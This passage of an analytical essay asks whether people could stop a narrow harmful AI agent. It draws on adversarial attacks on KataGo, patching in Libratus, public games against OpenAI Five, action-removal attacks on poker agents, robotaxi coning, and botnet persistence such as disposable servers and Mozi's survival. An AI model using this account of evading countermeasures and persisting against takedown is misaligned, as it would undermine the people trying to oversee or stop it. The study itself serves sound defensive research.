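This seems at first to favour the defender, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. Both can be true, because the defender's task depends on who has to find the attack. An operator who already has examples of an attack can train against it with little effort. To stop attacks before anyone uses them, however, the operator must put resources into searching for them and find every serious one, while an attacker needs only one that works.

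The same pattern has turned up outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that diagnoses errors in a quantum computer. The attacking program succeeded 91.2% of the time. After the researchers retrained the network on these attacks, the same attacker succeeded only 16.2% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. They then trained a new attacker, and most of its successes came from a weak point that the old one had not exploited.

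### What repairs do for persistence

If nobody updates an agent, an attack that beat it will keep working. Anyone can still download the June 2022 network, and the original adversary should still win about 97% of its games against it, since neither has changed. An agent that isn't updated may even become easier to beat as attackers improve. The last adversary of the nine-round contest beat every earlier victim, including those that had held off the adversaries trained against them.

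An agent with maintainers partly recovers. The first repair of KataGo largely stopped the original attack within five months, and the second stopped two newer attacks within three months. That would be far too slow for some harmful agents. A bidding bot that loses money on every auction could be bankrupt in a day. A fraud program that can stop operating while its operator retrains it has a better chance of lasting.

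KataGo's developers also had help that a harmful agent's operator might not get. The researchers told them about the attacks, and they could train KataGo on positions from the adversaries' games. People trying to stop a harmful agent would keep their method secret as long as they could, so its operator would have to work out what went wrong from the agent's defeats. In Go, though, the record of a lost game shows a good deal.

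*Beyond the Board* says that new attacks on repaired programs needed more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo, but some needed less. The original adversary took 2,223 V100 days to train. The gift adversary took 1,865 and the new adversary that exploited bamboo joints took 1,401, although both rarely won once their victims searched deeply. The adversaries that beat KataGo's own repaired networks with loops took between 3,378 and 4,476, counting the earlier training on which they built. An attacker who already has the earlier adversary needs only the extra training, which took 1,155 V100 days for the May 2023 network, 1,098 for December 2023 and 293 for May 2024. As far as these runs show, the repairs increased the computing needed mainly for attackers who have no earlier adversary to build on and want an attack that still works against deep search.

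Hiding the repaired version might raise it further, since all these attackers could practise against their target. But the ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. Other attacks transferred poorly, and the gift attack hardly at all. Keeping a new version secret would therefore give an operator some protection, but not reliable protection.

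Another repair needs no retraining. The researchers call a program *human-robust* if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and do substantially better. None of the repaired programs meets this standard, so an operator who watched the games and knew about loops could rescue KataGo by choosing a few moves for it. The operator would supply the knowledge that the program still lacked.

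### Remedies nobody has tried on KataGo

Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust Go program may be possible. One route is to find attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest changing how the program learns.

In *population training*, a program practises against varied opponents instead of only itself, which might expose it to loops before an enemy does. The evidence from other games is discouraging. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter, which appear to date from 2024. An agent trained only against the game's built-in opponents lost 99% of its matches to an adversary trained to exploit it. Agents from two kinds of population training still lost between 88% and 97%. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.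 But the game's built-in opponents beat most of these agents too, so population training might achieve more with an agent as strong as KataGo.

Other methods try to find an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each of these strategies has an exploitability of zero. Related methods have beaten professionals at poker, and one called DeepNash plays the board game Stratego, which has far more possible courses of play than Go. In games of that size, these methods only approximate an equilibrium, and nobody has shown how well they would resist a determined attacker in Go.

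A new measurement from a card game suggests that the way an agent chooses its moves also matters. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied Legends of Code and Magic, a game designed for AI competitions in which players hide their cards. The reigning champion, ByteRL, picks its moves straight from a network, without search. Rubin built agents that guess many possible hands for the opponent, plan a whole turn, and choose the plan that does best on average. He then trained separate attackers against frozen copies of ByteRL and of two search agents, which knew what cards were in the opponent's deck:

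| Agent | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled hands | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 sampled hands | 69.3% |

On the scale used for KataGo, the attackers' results put exploitability at no less than about 0.80 for ByteRL and about 0.24 and 0.39 for the two search agents. In direct play, ByteRL and the search agents were much closer. An agent that sampled 64 hands won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL when it treated every available card as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, and 56.6% when it guessed the deck from the cards that the competition's runner-up tended to choose. It would therefore have been hard to predict from ordinary games how differently the agents would perform under attack. The search agents' bounds may be low partly because the attacker was poorly suited to them, and a better one could only raise the bounds. The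 search agent that sampled more hands also lost more often to its attacker, so more search does not reliably protect an agent.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while its opponents are still learning to beat it. Every attack described here relied on a victim that did not change for thousands of games. A program that changed after each suspicious defeat would deny attackers that practice, and if it updated itself without an operator, premise 3 would no longer apply to it. However, opponents could exploit the updates by deliberately losing or winning games to teach the program bad habits.

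## How people find a weakness and change the conditions

The researchers who beat KataGo could practise against a frozen copy of it, but people trying to stop an agent that is already running usually have to learn about it from the outside.

People have to notice the agent, see how it responds, try again after failing, and be in a position to act on what they find. If the agent affects many people, they also need to share what works. Even a very brittle agent can survive if just one of these is missing. For example, sellers who mistake the bot that buys used cameras for an ordinary buyer have no reason to look for its weaknesses. A seller who does suspect a bot learns little if the site hides who is bidding, and may not be able to afford many experiments. One who discovers that the bot overpays for cameras with a misspelt brand name may keep quiet and take the profit. And someone who knows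 how to bankrupt the bot can't do it without an account on the site.

### Disguise and overnight repairs

In July 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI company, put its program AlphaStar on the public European servers of StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that players could opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar but would not know which matches those were. DeepMind wanted to test AlphaStar against people's usual strategies, and people may try unusual ones if they know they are facing a program.

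According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players still spotted three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed the accounts doing things that a human would find extremely difficult. DeepMind responded by regularly switching accounts, among other tricks. AlphaStar finished with 61 wins in 90 games against high-ranking players. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Players had little chance to look for such strategies in a blind trial, so the 61 wins are poor evidence that AlphaStar could survive opposition, though they are good evidence of its skill. AlphaStar also relied on DeepMind to keep it hidden, because it could not change accounts itself.

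In 2017, four poker professionals played a 20-day contest against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus took an early lead of $193,000. South China Morning Post's *The world’s best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reports that the professionals studied its play and cut the lead to $51,000 with big wins on days four and six. Then Libratus pulled away again. In a Carnegie Mellon announcement, Tuomas Sandholm, one of its creators, attributed this to an algorithm that worked out each night which holes in Libratus's strategy the professionals had found and exploited that day, and patched the top three.

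The professionals also had trouble seeing what had changed. They normally played online with a display of statistics about their opponents, which they didn't have at the casino in Pittsburgh. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), one of them, Daniel McAulay, says they could never be sure whether Libratus was folding less often than before. Luck decides so many poker hands that a player needs a lot of them to tell whether a trick has stopped working, and by then Libratus may have had another night of repairs.

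Libratus is a partial exception to premise 3. It handled only poker, yet its software found and fixed its own weaknesses overnight, while the repairs to KataGo took months. People had written the repair procedure and provided the supercomputer that ran it, so Libratus still depended on an operator, but the operator did not have to understand each weakness.

### Dota 2 and the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Small soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march from each base towards the other.

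OpenAI first built a bot for one-on-one games of Dota 2. In August 2017, it beat one top professional 10–0 and another, Sumail, 6–0, and Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI also set the bot up at a tournament and let people try to beat it however they liked. They played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked. Players could lure the bot's creeps into chasing them until dozens were following them around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell. They could buy two items that made them faster than the bot at the start. Some very skilled players killed the bot early by landing several hits in quick succession.

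OpenAI could fix such weaknesses in the bot quickly. Earlier that week, a professional had won a game by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI added the item to the bot's training, and it expected to fix the new exploits the same way.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2, trained for ten months, mostly against itself. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one such win does not prove that an agent can handle everything people might try. When OpenAI (2019) announced a public test, it said it did not know how far clever strategies could exploit OpenAI Five. Anyone could play against the agent from 18 to 21 April.

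Over those four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them before the main game began. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five still won 99.0%.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot first lost after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The news site ONE Esports names the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations that the human side had cheated.

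Another team beat OpenAI Five in ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, the players avoided large group fights, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily, and advanced along separate routes instead. They killed the enemy creeps before these reached their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so OpenAI Five could not break through. The players also used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to attack its buildings and escape. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the ancient as soon as it was exposed, because the agent was slow to defend it.

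Players had nearly everything they needed to find a strategy like this. They knew they were playing against bots, saw the result of every attempt and could start another game without losing anything. They also compared notes on Reddit and Discord. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked.

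The result can be read as a quick win for people. Within days, an agent that had just beaten the world champions was losing over and over to a plan that its opponents could understand and repeat. They worked it out with almost no computing power and without a private copy of the agent.

Almost everyone who played OpenAI Five lost. By WIN.gg's count, about 15,000 people took part in the competitive games, and only 115 of them won. GamesBeat reports that most of these 115 held the game's top rank. Even the teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games. Sharing weaknesses does not seem to have helped ordinary players much. Three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games, and another 26 won in the next 6,257, so the rate of new winners rose only from three to about four per 1,000 games. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the community had catalogued every weakness but found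 none of the easy exploits that work against hand-programmed bots. He had an interest in saying so, but the results support his claim. Beating KataGo without computer assistance during the game likewise took a strong amateur.

Which reading matters for a harmful agent depends on how many people have to beat it. If one defeat ends its activity, for instance by emptying its account, a single capable team can stop it. An agent that tries to defraud thousands of people separately can lose to the few who know how to handle it and still defraud the rest.

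Players also could not take the agent outside its range in the most obvious way, by picking unfamiliar heroes. Dota 2 had 117 heroes, but the public games allowed only the 17 that OpenAI Five had trained to play with and against. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 but could not bring the extra heroes to a professional level in time. People might have won far more often if they could have picked any hero. The event also ended after four days, so nobody knows whether players would have kept improving.

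### Eight Marines and a detector

Dota players can only do what the game allows. Some US Marines had more freedom when they tested a system for detecting people that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed in its Squad X programme. Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

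For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

The system had learned what a walking person looks like, which the Marines knew or could easily guess. They also knew, as anyone watching would have, that a person under a box is still a person. The story illustrates premises 1 and 2 very well, because the Marines needed only a day, a box and a tree to defeat the system.

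The test with the Marines is much weaker evidence because it is an anecdote that a DARPA official, Phil Root, told Scharre. Task & Purpose gives no date for the test and does not say how reliably the system detected Marines who walked up to it normally. The system also barely counts as an agent, since it was a detector with few actions of its own. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test does not show what such systems could do in 2023.

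The Marines could also fail safely. In a war, a soldier whose disguise fails may be shot before they can try another or tell anyone what went wrong.

### Taking away an agent's actions

People can also limit what an agent is able to do without interfering with its judgement. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tested this in small games, mostly simplified forms of poker. The basic version, Leduc poker, has six cards, two rounds of betting and at most three actions to choose from: fold, call or raise.

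The victim first learned the game by playing against itself. A second program, the attacker, then learned which of the victim's legal actions to remove in each situation, always leaving at least one. The victim received no sign that any actions were missing. In each of the attack's 20 to 25 rounds, the victim trained for 500 hands under the current restrictions, and then the attacker adjusted them to make the victim lose more.

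Kujur compared this attacker with one that removed actions at random. The larger versions of the game use more cards, so the victim can face many more distinct situations:

| Situations the victim can face | Result per hand, no removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned loss ÷ random loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
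| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

In a separate test on the smallest version, Kujur made the random attacker interfere in the same number of situations as the learned one. The learned attacker still did about 2.2 times as much damage, so its advantage there came from choosing the right situations.

A formula shows which situations those are. The damage from removing the victim's best action in situation *h* is roughly

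ρ(h) · [Q(h, a\*) − Q(h, a′)]

Here ρ(h) is how often the victim reaches the situation, and Q(h, a) is its average result if it takes action *a* there. The best action is a\*, and a′ is the one the victim has to take when a\* is removed. Removing a\* therefore lowers the victim's average result most when the situation comes up often and the next best action is much worse. The formula is approximate because each removal also changes what happens later in the game.

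People who disable one capability of an agent without knowing what it can use instead may achieve nothing. In a game on a 5 × 5 grid, a victim tries to reach a goal before a predator intercepts it, and scores 0.70 on average when it can move freely. Kujur's learned attacker cut this to −0.58. Always forbidding the victim to move up had no effect, because the victim found another route and scored 0.71. In a second grid game, where two players collected resources, the same fixed ban helped the victim.

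In the poker game with 389 situations, Kujur fixed the restrictions and trained a victim for another 15,000 hands, but its results showed no trend towards recovery. The restrictions may have left it little room to improve. A player that can't raise with a strong hand or fold a weak one will lose money however well it learns. Unless we know the best possible result under the same restrictions, we can't tell whether the victim failed to learn or had no way to do better. The opponent was usually a copy of the same learning agent without the restrictions, so it could also learn to exploit them.

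These results come from one researcher's preprint and cover games with at most five actions. The attacker was also unusually powerful, because it could see the victim's private cards and change the victim's options before every decision. When Kujur let it see only public information in basic Leduc poker, the victim still lost 1.71 per hand, compared with 2.30 against the attacker with full information and 0.98 when options were removed at random. So people may not need to see an agent's private information to make good choices about which options to remove. They do need control over those options, which mostly belongs to whoever runs the platform the agent works on. An auction site that can reject a bot's individual bids can also close the bot's account, so careful targeting matters most to people who control only a few of an agent's options.

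### Jamming drones

Drones in Ukraine show what can happen when one side removes something the other depends on. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre, who had visited Ukraine earlier that year, reported that both sides used large numbers of drones and that human pilots steered most of them by radio. A drone that loses its link to the pilot is useless, so both sides jammed the signals heavily and lost drones at a very high rate.

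Jamming works as well on a skilled pilot as on a bad one, and it requires no knowledge of how a particular pilot flies or what might confuse him. But a remotely piloted drone is not a narrow agent, because a person supplies nearly all of its judgement. The losses show only that cutting communications can stop a machine that needs them.

Ukrainian developers were trying to build drones that could fly the last part of their route without a link to the pilot. Scharre watched a demonstration in which the pilot selected a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into it. The very simple software locked onto a patch of pixels and kept the drone centred on them, without sophisticated machine learning. Scharre described the developer as basically a man in his garage. One Ukrainian company claimed to have used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, but nobody had independently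 verified this.

Jamming gave people a reason to make their drones more autonomous. A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres has hardly any world knowledge, but jamming cannot stop it during that stretch. Defenders have to try something else, and the drone's lock on a patch of pixels probably has weaknesses. Smoke or a decoy might break the lock, for instance, but they have to work within seconds, before the drone reaches its target and does its damage. Each drone makes one attack, so what defenders learn from it helps only if the next one works the same way.

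### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise, which wanted to expand their services in the city. NPR (2023) describes two people in masks running up to a car, checking that nobody was inside and placing the cone. The car's lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. If the tactic worked, the car would not move until somebody removed the cone.

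Anyone could see the cars and tell at once whether a cone had worked. Cones are cheap, so a failed attempt cost little. The method was also easy to share, because a person could copy it after watching it once, which was not true of the winning strategy in Dota 2. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that videos of the method drew millions of views. The main risk was legal. Waymo called the practice vandalism, and members of the group spoke to reporters only anonymously because they were unsure whether it was lawful.

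The protesters only needed to know that a car with a cone on it would stay put, not how the software worked. Presumably the cars stopped because their makers had designed them to stop when something seemed wrong. That is sensible for a taxi, but someone who built an agent to do harm could leave that response out. The cones are therefore good evidence that people find simple ways to interfere with machines they meet every day, but weaker evidence that a harmful machine would be as easy to stop.

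The cars did not stay stopped for long either. A reporter from Mission Local went out with the group and saw it stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes, but in the protesters' experience, a company team could arrive in as little as ten minutes to free a car. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet. The company had good reason to play them down, but it was probably right, because a few people with cones can block only a few cars at a time, and one employee can free each car by lifting the cone off.

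Safe Street Rebel used political pressure as well as cones. It timed its "Week of Cone" for the run-up to a vote, planned for 13 July, in which state regulators would decide whether the companies could expand. Activists urged residents to press the officials at the meeting.

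## How long malware lasts once defenders know of it

Malware is software that misuses or damages other people's computers. Companies, universities and police forces have spent decades collecting it, analyzing it and trying to shut it down. Some of them publish how long it survived, and these records are the main evidence on persistence.

### Where the comparison holds

Much malware behaves like a narrow agent. A program that infects home routers, for example, scans the internet for more routers, tries common passwords on them and infects those where a password works, without anyone supervising each step. It has no representation of the router's owner, the security companies studying it or the police.

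The comparison is weak in other ways. Most malware doesn't learn, and it also has an operator, who may release a new version the day after defenders block the old one. Many infected devices are in homes where nobody checks them, whereas a harmful agent on a company's own servers might be much easier to reach. The records also cover only malware that somebody found, so they leave out any program that has run unnoticed for ten years.

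### What researchers time

Many of the measurements concern *botnets*, which are networks of infected devices, called bots. A newly infected device fetches a malware file from a download server. The file contains the address of a *control server*, through which the operator sends the bot its orders. "How long does malware last?" can therefore mean several things:

| What researchers time | What ends its life | What may carry on |
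|---|---|---|
| A single file | The operator stops distributing it | Copies already running, and new versions |
| A control server | It stops answering for good | The operator, using another server |
| One device's infection | Someone restarts, cleans or replaces the device | Infections elsewhere |
| A malware family, whose members share much of their code | Nobody spreads any version of it | Other malware that borrowed its code |
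| A criminal operation | The people behind it give up or go to prison | Other groups with the same tools |

Persistence also excludes the time before discovery. If an operator abandons a server before anyone notices it, defenders have not shortened its life. Most studies record only when researchers first and last saw something, which mixes the time before discovery with the time after it.

### Files and servers that last a few days

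Tanabe, Watanabe and colleagues (*Disposable Botnets*, 2022) studied malware that infects internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras. They set up honeypots, which are real or imitation devices left open to attack so that researchers can observe the attacks. Over 36 months, with gaps, between October 2016 and January 2021, they collected 64,260 malware files and identified 35,494 download servers and 4,736 control servers.

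About 80% of the files from the three main families, Bashlite, Mirai and Tsunami, appeared for less than three days. In the data up to May 2019, about 70% of the download and control servers were active for five days or less and 90% for 14 days or less, though a few lasted more than 150 days. In 2020, about 90% of control servers lasted less than five days.

The bots were poorly equipped to survive the loss of a control server. Only 6% of the files that tried to reach one in the first two periods tried more than one. In late 2019, the researchers let 50 files run for up to a week each, blocking their attacks but letting them communicate with their control servers. Most lost contact within a day or two. The shortest connection lasted 30 minutes and the longest 142 hours. No server sent its bots a new version or a new address before it went silent, and every bot kept trying to reach the old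 address.

This fits premise 3 well, at least the part about self-repair, because the bots had one way to reach their operators and no means of finding another. Restarting an infected device usually removes this kind of malware. Until then, a bot that has lost contact with its operators keeps scanning for vulnerable devices, but it can't recruit them once its download server is gone. An earlier version of the study, *Disposable botnets* (2020), suggests that operators use bots immediately after capturing them, abandon them, and perhaps capture them again later. The same router could therefore be infected many times.

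These lifetimes run from the first sighting to the last. Attackers may have kept spreading a file elsewhere after they stopped sending it to the honeypots, and the data do not show whether defenders contributed to a server's disappearance.

### Servers that only seem dead

For *MalNet* (2022), Davanian and Faloutsos collected new malware files from two public databases every day from March 2021 to March 2022 and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing malware safely. They identified 1,160 control-server addresses from 1,447 files. They defined a server's lifespan as the time between the first and last sightings of a file that pointed to it. By this measure, 80% of servers lasted one day and the mean was four days, although the paper's introduction gives the one-day share as close to two thirds.

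Some of those one-day lifespans come from the method. Roughly 40% of the servers with numerical addresses appeared in only one file, so their lifespan was recorded as one day however long they really ran.

A server that does not answer may also still be running. Davanian and Faloutsos probed seven control servers every four hours for two weeks. None answered all six probes in a day, and after a successful probe, the next one failed 91% of the time. *BotScan* (2026) reports a similar pattern over 20 days. The median server answered about one probe in ten, assuming all were active throughout. The researchers were still finding new servers on the last day. If a live server answers one probe in ten at random, a researcher who gives up after ten probes has about a 35% chance of getting no answer and wrongly recording it as dead.

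This makes another of Davanian and Faloutsos's results hard to interpret. In 60% of cases, a file's control server already seemed dead on the day the file appeared in the public databases, but some of these servers may only have been silent. If most had really shut down, defenders who relied on the databases usually learned of the files too late to have caused the shutdowns.

### Why a median of one day can mislead

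Suppose 90% of an operator's control servers last one day and 10% last 300 days. The median lifetime is one day. The mean is much higher:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 300 = 30.9 days

If the operator starts 100 servers every day, then after 300 days the servers running on any given day are that day's 90 short-lived ones and ten long-lived ones from each of the past 300 days. Long-lived servers therefore make up 3,000 of the 3,090 running, or about 97%. If nobody intervened, a server picked at random from those running would last roughly another 145 days on average.

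So even if an operator's median server lasts only a day, almost all the servers running at a given time can be ones that last most of a year. People trying to shut the network down have to deal with these running servers, whereas the median is calculated from every server the operator starts.

If 80% of the servers in *MalNet* lasted one day and the mean was four, the other 20% must have averaged 16 days. If new servers started at a steady rate, that longer-lived 20% would make up 80% of the servers running at any moment. If two thirds lasted one day, as stated in the introduction, the other third would make up about 83%.

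Davanian and Faloutsos also observed 17 control servers sending commands for attacks that flood a target with traffic. These servers lasted about ten days on average. Operators may keep their more reliable servers for attacks, or researchers may have more chances to see an attack command when a server lasts longer.

Measurements with a time limit also hide long lifetimes. In an undated analysis, the security company VulnCheck tracked servers running common attack tools over a 90-day window. The median time a server was present was one day for Gh0st RAT, 12.5 days for Cobalt Strike and 90 days for Metasploit. At least half of the Metasploit servers were present for the whole window, as was at least one server for nearly every tool. The data don't show how long these servers lasted in total.

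Other recent figures are also easy to misread. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) looked at open directories, which are publicly accessible folders that often contain malicious files. The median directory stayed reachable for one day in April 2025, but Censys got substantially different lifespans when it tracked how long similar contents persisted. Spamhaus' *Botnet Report Jan-Jun 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. The fall could mean fewer botnets or longer-lived servers, because an operator who replaces a server every day adds about 180 to a half-yearly count, while one who keeps the same server adds only one.

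We also can't easily tell whether lifetimes have shortened over the years. ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts* reports that the network company Level 3 found that control servers lasted 38 days on average in early 2015, but an average can't be compared with the recent medians. ITPro adds that a server may go offline because its owner upgraded some software, even if nobody has discovered the malware.

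### Activity before anyone noticed

Malware that doesn't last long after discovery may have been active for a long time before it. Lever, Kotzias and colleagues tried to measure this earlier period in *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication*. They gathered sandbox records of 26.8 million malware samples from January 2011 to August 2015 and listed the domain names that the samples looked up. A computer looks up a domain name, such as example.com, to find the matching numerical address. They then searched for the same names in more than five billion records from a large American internet provider.

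About 327,500 domains remained after invalid and harmless ones were removed. Of these, 302,953 had been active at least two weeks before anyone analysed the corresponding malware. For domains linked to known malware families, this delay averaged 623 days.

However, a domain can be active before any malware uses it. An attacker may have bought an expired domain, or pointed a new one at harmless sites for months to give it a good reputation. Some of the malware also used legitimate services that anyone can sign up for. Lever and colleagues discuss these possibilities and suspect that their filters failed to remove some harmless domains. Their results are good evidence that defenders often discover malware late, but the figure of 623 days is probably a poor estimate of how long the malware had been running. The data are also more than ten years old.

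The study also shows how much an observed lifetime depends on which records researchers use. Most of the domains appeared only once in almost five years of sandbox records, which made them look disposable, but the internet provider's records showed that many stayed in use for years.

A malware family can last far longer than any of its parts. Mydoom, a worm that spreads by email, first appeared in January 2004, and Lever and colleagues were still receiving active variants in August 2015.

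### After the first report

Two cases in *The Circle Of Life* (Alrawi, Lever and colleagues, 2021) come closer to measuring persistence, because we know when defenders learned of each domain involved. The paper examines more than 166,000 malware samples for internet-connected devices, collected in 2019, and reconstructs the history of two domains that attackers used to distribute malware. Somebody reported each domain to URLhaus, a public database of malware addresses, about 50 minutes after it began pointing to the server that distributed the files. One domain then stayed in operation for about 16 days and the other for six.

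Defenders therefore noticed these domains within an hour, but the domains still lasted days or weeks, and defenders may not have been the ones who shut them down. Alrawi and colleagues think this is long enough for the attackers, because such malware can infect many devices quickly. The domain that lasted six days was one of five that pointed to the same server between January and July 2019, and that server seems to have distributed similar malware for about six months.

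Bots that had already downloaded the malware did not need the domain, because they contacted their control server at a fixed numerical address. Most of the samples worked this way, and fewer than 7% of those that used the network looked up a domain name.

Alrawi and colleagues trace this partly to a bug. Most malware of this kind builds on the leaked source code of Mirai, which sometimes sends garbled requests when it looks up a domain. Every Mirai variant they checked had inherited the fault. A separate problem in the build tools made more than 8,000 samples crash on startup. Some newer variants contained a fix for another crash, but a person had written it. Malware of this kind does not repair itself, as premise 3 assumes, and even its human authors can leave a serious fault in place for years.

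### One domain name and the end of WannaCry's first wave

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It spread rapidly from 12 May 2017 using a hacking tool leaked from America's National Security Agency. Before it infected and encrypted a computer, it tried to contact a nonsensical domain name that nobody had registered. According to TechCentral, it went ahead with the attack if it got no answer and shut down if the domain was active.

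The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the domain on the first day and registered it for £8.50 to monitor the infections, not knowing that this would stop them. Registering such domains was part of his job, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year (Hutchins, *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks*, 2017). *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (Virus Bulletin, 2017) argues that somebody was bound to register this domain because the practice is so common.

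Nobody knows for certain why WannaCry checked the domain. Virus Bulletin mentions a theory that its makers wanted an off switch in case it spread out of control. Another theory is that the check was meant to detect sandboxes, many of which answer every internet request, even one to a domain that does not exist. An answer would be a sign that somebody was probably studying the program.

If the sandbox theory is right, Hutchins made every computer that could reach his domain look like a sandbox to WannaCry. The program's makers had assumed that the domain would stay unregistered. After Hutchins registered it for £8.50, the program could not tell a sandbox from an ordinary computer that could reach the domain. This would be a clear example of premises 1 and 2.

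Reported infections soon began to fall, but people had to keep the domain online. According to Connecticut College's *The Attack*, attackers flooded it with traffic, and Hutchins spent weeks defending it with help from the companies Kryptos Logic and Cloudflare. If the domain had gone down, any copies still running could have resumed their attacks. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that checked a different domain. Check Point registered that one too, and about one infected computer per second tried to contact it. The code was otherwise much like earlier versions, so somebody had got round the first countermeasure with a small change. Registering a domain would not have stopped a version without the check.

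WannaCry supports the claim that people can stop a narrow program quickly when it depends on something fixed that they can find and take over. But few programs depend on something that people can use to switch them off completely. When a Mirai bot loses its control server, it gets no more orders but keeps scanning. Registering the domain also didn't restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

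### Parts that operators throw away

Researchers disagree about how well botnets with short-lived servers withstand takedowns, which are actions to disable a malware network's control servers or remove its infections. Alrawi and colleagues write that fixed addresses make botnets less resilient to takedowns, while Tanabe and colleagues conclude that disposable botnets are very resistant to them. They can both be right, because taking down a control server permanently cuts off the bots that have only its address, but the operator was probably going to abandon those bots within days anyway and can capture others with a new file and a new server.

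Many of the servers that seemed to last only a few days may have been a handful of servers that kept changing address. Tanabe and colleagues found that a single cloud provider hosted 39% of the control servers they detected, and that attackers used the addresses there one after another. A customer of that provider could get a new address by copying a server and deleting the original. The researchers suspect that a few customers, or even one, were doing this to get around lists of blocked addresses.

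Blocking may therefore be one reason the addresses are so short-lived, without shortening the operation much. The measurements do support the narrower claim that a bot stays cut off once it loses its operator. This matters for a bot because it needs orders from its control server. A harmful agent with no operator would be cut off from the start, but if it pursues its own goal, it may not need any orders. Someone would still have to find it and remove it from every machine it was running on.

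Tanabe and colleagues think the only effective responses to disposable botnets are to arrest the people who run them or to fix the enormous number of vulnerable devices. Police have made arrests and owners have cleaned up some devices, but by 2022 neither had been enough to change the overall situation.

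## What keeps a system going without knowledge of the world

Most malware cannot repair itself, but a system can survive opposition without self-repair. New copies can replace the ones people remove, or operators can rebuild what defenders destroy. If the copies differ by chance, those that a countermeasure misses can multiply. So, contrary to premise 3, people won't necessarily soon stop a system that cannot repair itself.

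### Mozi, a botnet nobody seems to run

Mozi, which appeared in September 2019, infects routers, video recorders and other cheap internet-connected devices. An infected device scans the internet for others and tries a fixed set of known security flaws and weak passwords on them. It also stores the malware file and passes it to each device it infects, so defenders have no central download server to shut down. There is no central control server either. Each infected device keeps a list of 128 others, and the devices pass orders to one another.

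In late 2023, somebody sent the Mozi botnet an update that deleted the Mozi malware and installed itself instead. Nobody knows who did it, but the suspects are Mozi's creators and the Chinese authorities. Many observers called it a complete takedown.

*MoZombie*, a 2026 study from Delft University of Technology by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, searched for surviving bots over ten months in 2025. The researchers recorded attacks on otherwise unused internet addresses and queried known bots for their lists of other bots. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so the botnet seems to be nearly as big as it was before the kill switch.

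The botnet has survived without any visible maintenance. The newest flaw that the bots exploited dates from 2022, and no new version of the malware or new set of orders appeared during the study. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was 49 hours. These figures are probably too low, since the researchers timed a bot only from its contacts with their own addresses. But the number of bots stayed roughly steady for months, so new infections must have been replacing lost ones at about the same rate.

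The study does not cover the weeks just after the kill switch, so we can't tell whether the update removed nearly every infection and the botnet grew back, or whether it missed many devices.

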